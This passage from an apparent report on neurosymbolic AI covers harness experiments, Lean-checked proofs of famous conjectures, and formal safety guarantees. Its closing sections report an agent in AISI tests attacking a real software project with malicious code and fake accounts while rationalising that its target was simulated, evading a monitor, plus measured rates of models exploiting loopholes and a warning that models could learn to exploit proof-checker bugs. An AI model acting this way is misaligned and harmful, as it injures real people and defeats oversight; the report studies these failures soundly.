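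Marcus has recently been less positive. In an interview discussed in an Infobae column, he accuses AI companies of surrounding their models with traditional programming while telling the public that bigger models explain the progress. He calls these additions "patches" and wants the field to start from scratch. The charge of concealment is weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on harness design, though the columnist found that the ones he checked never used the word "symbolic". The complaint about patches is consistent with what Marcus wrote in April, when he called Claude Code's symbolic part a mess and neurosymbolic AI only a starting point. He wants systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, and a permission system contains very little of these.

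### Changing the model and the software separately

Experiments can test the causal claim by running several models in several harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models and three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing.

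| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the harness explained 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. The harness had a bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi.

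*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on 100 tasks from an older programming benchmark. The minimal harness could not shorten a long conversation, retry a failed tool or check results. The improved version could shorten conversations and retry failed tools. The full version also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

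| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

On average, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in the scores as changing the model, but in the experiment by Dan and colleagues, the model mattered about nine times as much as the harness.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each team chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three closely matched models and made one harness intentionally bare, and both choices make the harness seem to matter more relative to the model. Dan and colleagues compared three harnesses that people already use, on tasks that two of their models almost always solved, so no harness could have improved those two models' scores much. With 100 tasks and two runs of each, a score near 55% also has a standard error of about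 3.5 points, which is as large as most of the differences between Zhang's models. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are harder to attribute to chance.

More software is not always better, though. Zhang and colleagues also cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Barbaste and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent, with roughly 100 lines of code, has scored in the same range as harnesses a thousand times its size, although each system's developers measured their own scores, with different models and at different times.

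A harness can make a big difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models play games they have never seen. Its organisers now run each model in a minimal harness, which is the same for all models, and in one adapted to the memory features that the model's developer provides. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% in the minimal harness and 99.1% in the adapted one. Better models made an even bigger difference, raising the best score in the minimal harness from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November.

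Memory features of this kind don't do the model's reasoning for it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company changed two settings. One kept the model's chain of thought from one move to the next, and the other summarised old material when the conversation grew too long. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither setting added rules about the games. The gain shows how much surrounding software can matter, but it is poor evidence for symbolic reasoning because the software only preserved the model's own reasoning.

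Averages can also hide large effects on safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 safety outcomes and found that the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation. But for one DeepSeek model on one test, changing the scaffold moved the score by 47.5 percentage points. A company therefore has to test the combination of model and scaffold it plans to use.

### What neurosymbolic researchers ask for

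If nearly every commercial system counts as neurosymbolic, a useful standard has to be based on what the explicit parts provide. Chiatti and 16 other researchers proposed such a standard in August 2026, after a seminar on practical uses of neurosymbolic AI. The standard's four principles form the acronym RAIL, and each describes a range of designs.

| Principle | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How does the system reach its conclusions? | From implicit patterns in a network to formal logic |
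| Assurances | What shows that it meets its requirements? | From outside testing to requirements built into the design |
| Interfacing | How do people and the system exchange knowledge? | From a network's internal numbers to symbols with exact meanings |
| Learning | What shapes its behaviour? | From fixed knowledge, through data alone, to knowledge and data that improve each other |

The principles separate properties that the word "neurosymbolic" treats as one. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, has strong assurances because the rules of the game prevent illegal moves. People can also give it new rules, but it can't explain why a move is promising, so knowledge passes easily only from people to the program. A semantic loss does well on learning because it brings human knowledge into training, but it gives only a soft assurance. Constrained decoding gives a hard assurance, but only about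 the form of the output.

Chiatti and colleagues describe the reasoning in the ordinary code around commercial models as typically informal and say that assurances are its weakest point. They also concede that the lack of formal neurosymbolic methods isn't stopping companies from releasing products. They propose replacing brittle parts of this code with components that have a formal meaning but can still be adjusted by training. However, the $500 refund limit is useful precisely because training can't change it, so making such a rule adjustable has a drawback.

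The principles are only qualitative so far. Chiatti and colleagues say engineers will need formal definitions and measurements before they can use RAIL as a practical tool, and until then two teams could rate the same permission system quite differently.

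## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

In a coding agent, learned and explicit parts are so mixed that researchers can barely distinguish their contributions in experiments. The parts are easier to separate in mathematics, because one system can search for a proof and a different program can check it. In the autumn of 2026, language models settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, and a program called Lean checked the proofs.

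### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics as code so that a computer can check every step. A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem stated in terms of them, and a proof. de Moura, Lean's chief architect, uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. His definition is that a whole number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. In words, a proof goes like this:

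1. Assume that n is odd. By the definition, there is a k with n = 2k + 1.
2. To show that n × n is odd, the proof has to supply a whole number m with n × n = 2m + 1.
3. Choose m = 2k² + 2k.
4. Algebra confirms the choice, since (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

Finding the right m takes a small idea, but checking it takes only algebra.

People seldom write out every step of a proof. They use tactics, commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, and so can a language model that chooses them. Neither has to be trustworthy, because they only build a complete record of the proof, called the proof term, which a small program called the kernel then checks against fixed logical rules. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted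 proof terms. De Moura, in *Lean*, gives the example of a claim that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 leaves it unchanged. The kernel rejects this claim whatever tactics someone tries. Cyc's soundness, by contrast, depended on more than 1,100 separate reasoners.

The kernel is still software, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written other kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Checking a proof with several kernels works better than using a panel of language models whose errors overlap, though kernels that implement the same logic would all share any flaw in it.

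### Two routes at the Mathematical Olympiad

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students compete to solve six very hard problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two systems built around explicit reasoning, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the problems, which is silver-medal level.

AlphaProof solved three of the contest problems by writing proofs in Lean, after people had translated the problems. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that DeepMind converted about 80 million mathematical statements into formal language and used reinforcement learning to train the system on them. While working on a contest problem, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar problems and learned from them. It solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five of 609 contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry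 problem. Its language model suggested points and lines to add to the figure, and a symbolic engine deduced what followed from them.

A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. This wasn't a controlled comparison of the two methods, because the problems were new and the model was a year newer. But the result shows that a learned model can do mathematics at this level without a formal engine.

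The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that the formal route was slow because AlphaProof had to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library from scratch, whereas a mathematician or Deep Think can simply cite a known theorem. He expects the formal route to speed up as the library grows. Proofs written in prose need somebody to read them, which is easy for six contest answers but much harder for the 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

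### The results of autumn 2026

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each joining up to three of them with "or". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is that even the best algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with n. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis on 16 October 2026 and that a Lean check finished the next day. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the core of a similar algorithm on the same day without human input.

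Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√(log n)). The exponent per variable, 1/√(log n), shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it shrinks so slowly that going from a thousand variables to a trillion only halves it, and neither company's algorithm is practical for solving such problems. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before the company published it on 26 October.

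The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even integers. The zeros are closely connected to how the primes are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. Serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

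Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied.

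He published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems). Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, explains what they checked:

- **Statement.** The theorem is the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
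- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **Match.** Someone put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proves.
- **Validity.** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

The export is inert data, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have interfered with these checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if set theory is consistent, which addresses the worry about a flaw in Lean's own logic. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any unproved assumption would have appeared as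 a fourth axiom. The search for the proof took almost six weeks, while con-leche checked the export in just over three minutes.

### Discovery and certainty

Learned models supplied ideas for both results, and for the Exponential Time Hypothesis the formal check came after the discovery. The same happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Willison quotes the company's account that its agents found the result in about 88 hours and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to formalise and verify it. Programs that check answers may well have helped to train these models, as verifiable rewards do for reasoning models generally. Even so, these results contradict the claim that learned models cannot reason.

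Lean provided a reason to believe the proofs. If a model wrote each line of the Riemann proof correctly with a probability of 99.9999%, independently of the others, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be about one in 24 million. The model's record would therefore not justify accepting the proof, which was too long for anyone to read. Once the kernels had checked it, accepting it no longer depended on the model's reliability.

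Models now also do much of the work of writing proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that staff still helped to formalise the ten results the company published in August 2026. The following month, a team of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, using about six billion tokens, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The argument closely followed Andrew Wiles's, so this is evidence of skill at formalisation, not discovery. That skill still matters for trust, because formal checking used to be too laborious for most new mathematics.

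A certified proof may still leave mathematicians without an explanation, though this doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Fields medallist James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the Riemann proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines.

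If developers reward a model during training whenever Lean accepts its output, exploiting a bug in Lean earns the same reward as finding a real proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that this could produce models that are good at fooling people as well as kernels. Running several independent kernels on an inert export of the proof is a good defence, since a single bug would then rarely be enough to get a false proof accepted.

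### Whether it is the right theorem

A kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If somebody mistypes the definition of "odd" as n = k + 1 instead of n = 2k + 1, every whole number from 1 upwards counts as "odd". The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd still has a valid proof, but it means only that the square of a positive number is positive.

A famous conjecture can be misstated in the same way. The simplest formula for the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1. The function has no zeros there, so a version of the Riemann hypothesis restricted to that region would be trivially true, and every kernel would accept a short proof of it.

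The statement that Alpöge proved avoids this problem, and its origin makes it especially credible. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described their work on these functions in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis, more than a year before anyone had a proof. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. (Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the statement excludes s = 1.) A number theorist can check this statement and the definitions behind it without opening any of the 175,187 files. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a useful check on the definitions.

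The Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to state, because a formal version has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. A definition that counted some enormous calculation as a single step would make the hypothesis easy to refute. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expected OpenAI's proof to survive, but pointed out that people must compare the Lean statement with the claim in the paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version establishes a somewhat weaker time bound than the paper does, but one that still refutes the hypothesis.

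Definitions written by a model need particular care. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) points out that a project can pass all the usual tests, such as compiling and using only the standard axioms, even if a faulty definition changes what its theorem means. Anthropic gave a similar warning in November with Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, explains that Lean checks the statements in the formal files but not whether they capture everything in the 70-page paper.

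This formalisation problem also affects solvers, but it is much smaller in mathematics. People have to read a page or so of definitions instead of a whole proof, and they can reuse a good definition for decades.

### Proofs about programs

Software can also have proofs, because a program is a precise object and its behaviour follows from the rules of its language. The difficult part is often a loop, which may repeat any number of times. To reason about all the repetitions at once, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that meets three conditions:

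- It is true before the loop starts.
- If it is true before a repetition, it is still true afterwards.
- Once the loop has ended, it implies the result that the programmer wants.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program. A language model can guess one, though, and a verifier can check the guess.

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A program sets x to 1 and lets y be any number. While x is at most 10, it sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y ends up below 10. A model might propose the invariant "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The verifier rejects this because y could start as any number. The system then tests the two parts of the guess separately. The second part, "either x = 1 or x + y = 11", passes because x starts at 1 and every repetition makes the sum 11. When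 the loop ends, x is at least 11, so this part of the rejected guess is enough to prove that y is at most 0, and therefore below 10.

Pirzada and colleagues tested five open models on 499 verification problems in C. In the basic version, the model proposed whole invariants and the verifier accepted or rejected them. The full version added symbolic search. Before calling the model, it tried simple comparisons such as x ≥ 1 and kept those the verifier could prove. It also saved the valid parts of the model's failed guesses.

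| Model | Solved with whole guesses | Solved with symbolic search added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 |

The right-hand column gives the best of three runs with the extra search, while the version without it ran only once. Llama's other two runs solved 332 and 334 problems, so its gain was between 25 and 35. GPT-OSS-120B solved 428 in two of its three runs with the extra search, the same number as without it, apparently because it could already find the simple facts on its own.

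The verifier checked every answer in both columns, so the gains come only from the added search and filtering. These gains nearly disappeared for the strongest model, but its answers still needed checking because even a strong model can propose a false invariant. Learning was also valuable, since the best conventional verifier in the comparison solved 282 problems without a language model.

These guarantees also depend on a description of the world, in this case the computer. Fourteen of GPT-OSS-120B's 431 proofs hold only if whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, but C programs store them in a fixed number of bits, so they can overflow. Most of the test programs were short and had a single loop.

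Verifying larger programs is becoming feasible. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. "Correct" here means that the code meets its specification, which can be incomplete. For example, a natural requirement for a compression program is that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also meet it.

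### Why medicine, law and advice are different

A mathematical theorem depends only on its definitions and axioms, and mathematicians largely agree on both. A proof that a patient should take a blood thinner would need premises about how often the drug prevents strokes and causes bleeding in people like her. These estimates come from trials and have margins of error, and later trials may overturn them. The proof would also need a premise about how much risk of bleeding is acceptable to prevent a stroke, and patients differ on that. A proof checker could instantly check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a doctor who doubted the conclusion would probably be doubting a premise.

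Law has a different difficulty because many of its terms are vague on purpose. If a contract requires "reasonable" notice, two judges may disagree about whether ten days is enough. Replacing "reasonable" with "at least 14 days" would make the answer provable, but only by settling the question meant for the court. With everyday advice, such as whether to accept a job in another city, there may be no statement to prove, since the person asking may still be working out what they want.

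Formal checks can cover parts of these fields, such as dose calculations or a company's parental leave rules. But somebody has to formalise the facts about each new patient or dispute, whereas the Riemann hypothesis only has to be formalised once, however many people try to prove it.

These fields also provide much less automatic feedback for training. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of reliability in these fields. Trust there has to rest mainly on a system's measured performance, as it did for AI in the Swedish mammography trial.

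## Guarantees about what an AI system does in the world

A system's past performance is a weaker guide to its future behavior once it acts by itself, because its actions can lead to situations that no test included. Tests can also miss existing faults. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to argue that dangerous systems need a mathematical guarantee about their conduct. They compare today's AI to the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

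Their guarantee has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of a certain harm.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the model describes.

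The verifier has to follow explicit rules, but the AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. The world model can also be partly learned, though Dalrymple and colleagues rate models that experts have inspected higher than a learned simulator that nobody can read.

### A pump with a proved limit

Suppose a neural network controls the pump in a storm-water tank. The tank overflows when the water reaches level 10, and a storm begins with the water at level 4. The specification requires the chance of an overflow before the pump has emptied the tank to be at most one in 500,000. In the world model, while the pump runs, the water rises one level in 10% of hours and falls one level in the other 90%, regardless of what happened in earlier hours.

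A proof could go like this:

1. The verifier confirms that the network switches the pump on at every level from 1 to 9.
2. Somebody proposes a risk score for each level, s = 9^(level − 10). The score is 1 at level 10, 1/9 at level 9 and 1/531,441 at level 4.
3. The verifier works out the average score one hour later. It is 0.1 × 9s + 0.9 × s/9 = 0.9s + 0.1s = s, so on average the score stays the same.
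4. An overflow has a score of 1, and no score is negative. If the chance of an overflow were greater than the starting score, the average would have to rise. The chance is therefore at most 1/531,441, which meets the specification.

Engineers call such a score a certificate. Like a proof in Lean, it is easier to check than to find. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for a programme at the UK research agency ARIA, proposes training networks to find certificates for systems far too complicated for people to handle, such as power grids controlled by neural networks. A small, trusted program would then check the certificates.

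### If the model is wrong

The proof depends on the water rising in 10% of hours. If heavy rain has become twice as common, the water rises in 20% of hours and the chance of an overflow is about one in 4,100. That is roughly 130 times the proved limit, although the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for this. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee covering n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error per hour, the pump's guarantee holds for 24 hours with probability at least 99.76%. The remaining 0.24% is over a thousand times larger than the limit in the proof, so proving a tighter limit would barely improve the overall guarantee.

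A more cautious model, which assumes only that the chance of a rise never exceeds 20% and lets it vary from hour to hour, would help the engineers more. The same argument then works with 4 in place of 9, and the limit becomes one in 4,096. The pump now fails its specification, and the engineers learn that they need a tank with 14 levels. They could also add a monitor that compares the actual rainfall with the model and closes the inlet when the two disagree. Ammann's plan includes certified systems of this kind, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

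Rain and a pump are easy to model, but Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the threats people worry about most are not. Proofs apply to symbols, which match the physical world only roughly. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

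Guarantees are much harder to get in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for proofs that limit the harm from machines that make DNA. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would mean simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require starting data that we don't have. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that level of detail would fill about 1.4 million petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving limits on the harm from DNA machines would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

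A commenter on Dickson's article objects that he criticizes a much bigger task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That machine only has to compare each order with a list, so it doesn't need to simulate bodies. The objection is fair, but the narrower guarantee is much weaker, because an order for a new virus that isn't on the list would pass.

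Dalrymple and colleagues make two broader replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. This is right, and anyone who relies on a track record likewise assumes that the future will resemble the tests. The second is that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to rule out every harmful course of events, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The planning experiments suggest that ruling things out can be much harder than finding a single path.

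Because people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues propose to describe a person by a set of possible actions and to require the proof to hold for all of them. A larger set leaves the system with fewer permitted actions. For example, if the model of a street allows any pedestrian to step out at any moment, a car that must provably never hit anyone may hardly be able to move.

### Saying what counts as harm

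The pump's specification covers only the tank, so a controller that meets it perfectly would pass verification even if it flooded the houses downstream.

Harm is harder to define than an overflow. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context. Designers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a powerful system may then reduce complaints by making it difficult to complain. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think that, as far as anyone can tell, it is impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case. If so, the readable ethical rules that Lenat and Marcus wanted could never be complete.

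Proponents answer that many useful specifications are narrow. A specification for a self-driving car, for example, can define a collision without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI systems can also help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two drafts give different results. These replies make a good case for proofs about collisions, passwords and tanks, but they don't extend to a general assistant.

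Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, nevertheless wants the law to require a guarantee. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as governments ban the sale of drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring numerical limits more than requiring proofs, because drug companies get their numbers from trials on patients.

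### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another of the authors, is the most-cited computer scientist, according to *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025). His proposal, Scientist AI, relies much more on learning. It would estimate what is true and would have no goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated risk is too high.

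In the ideal case, the guardrail averages over every theory T:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ_T P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T).

Suppose an agent asks to switch off the pump for repairs. Under one theory, with a probability of 90%, the weather will stay dry and the risk of a flood is 0.1%. Under the other, with a probability of 10%, a storm is coming and the risk is 20%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the operators accept at most 1%, the guardrail blocks the repair, even though it would be safe under the more likely theory.

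Unlike Cyc, which applies rules that people wrote, a Scientist AI would learn its theories from data. It would keep rival theories and weight each by how well it explains the data. Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the sum. Under the definition used in this report, the network is learned, and only the rule that compares its estimate with 1% is explicit. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to improve with more computing power, because the training objective has a single best solution. Users can't infer from this how close a particular system has come to that solution.

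The case for safety depends on how the predictor learns. Today's models first imitate people and then learn to earn approval, and Bengio fears that either stage can instil unwanted goals, such as avoiding being switched off. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit he launched in 2025, describes two remedies. The training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor has to explain what people say without having to adopt it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance.

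The second remedy matters for election forecasts, for example. If a forecast influences voters, a system rewarded whenever its forecasts come true could learn to publish self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask for the probability of an outcome in an imagined world where the forecast has no effect.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, turns this into a mathematical argument. To cause serious harm on purpose, a predictor would have to coordinate false probabilities across many answers. Training penalises false probabilities and provides no compensating reward, so under the paper's assumptions a dangerous predictor is extremely unlikely to emerge. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

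Unintended errors are a serious gap in a guardrail. If it wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and an agent tries 1,000 independent variants, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. An agent with a goal would succeed more often by looking for the kinds of action that the guardrail wrongly approves.

### Where the two programmes stand

LawZero has made an argument and proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. It is now working on extensions that can act, which the argument does not cover.

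ARIA's programme, which Dalrymple led at first, has changed course. In 2024, it set out to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what the AI does. In November 2025, ARIA stopped funding the machine-learning part just before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. It moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models. By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

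The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing on cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Formal methods have already worked in cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, a verified operating-system core called seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. Of these areas, cybersecurity is the least affected by Dickson's objections, because programs are already made of symbols.

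### Judging an attack and carrying it out

Both proposals put a check outside the agent. If better reasoning led to better conduct, a sufficiently good reasoner might not need that check, because it would recognise harm and avoid it.

An incident in July 2026 counts against this hope. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a person to approve it, but the attempt failed.

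In October, AISI published replays of this case. The researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful, yet attacked when allowed to continue. Stating in the summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate.

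In its written reasoning, the model often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Random errors would have gone both ways, so the reasoning seems to have been biased towards conclusions that allowed the task to continue. In September, after reviewing other incidents, Anthropic had described the same fault and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

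Mythos 5 reasoned in this biased way more often than less capable Claude models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. So the ability to recognise harm was not enough, and greater capability did not help. However, these results come from cybersecurity tests, and AISI cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish what drove the model.

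Explicit rules could have helped without a theory of harm. A working block on connections outside the test network would have prevented the attack, whatever the model concluded about its target. A program could also ask a model before each risky action whether the action would be harmful, and block it if the answer was yes. This check would use Mythos 5's judgement about harm, which was often right. But the model that answers shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of the action. Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the attack, because the agent's faulty reasoning made it look justified.

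### How often models cheat

Models can also be compared by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security startup Gray Swan has published how often agents in 25 scenarios exploited loopholes instead of doing the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

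Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. A model that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the best model was Opus 5.5 at 11%, and a Grok model reached 78%.

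Some leading models have low cheating rates, which shows that capable systems don't have to cheat often, but not that capability is why the rates are low. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line as Gray Swan's best performer, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had.

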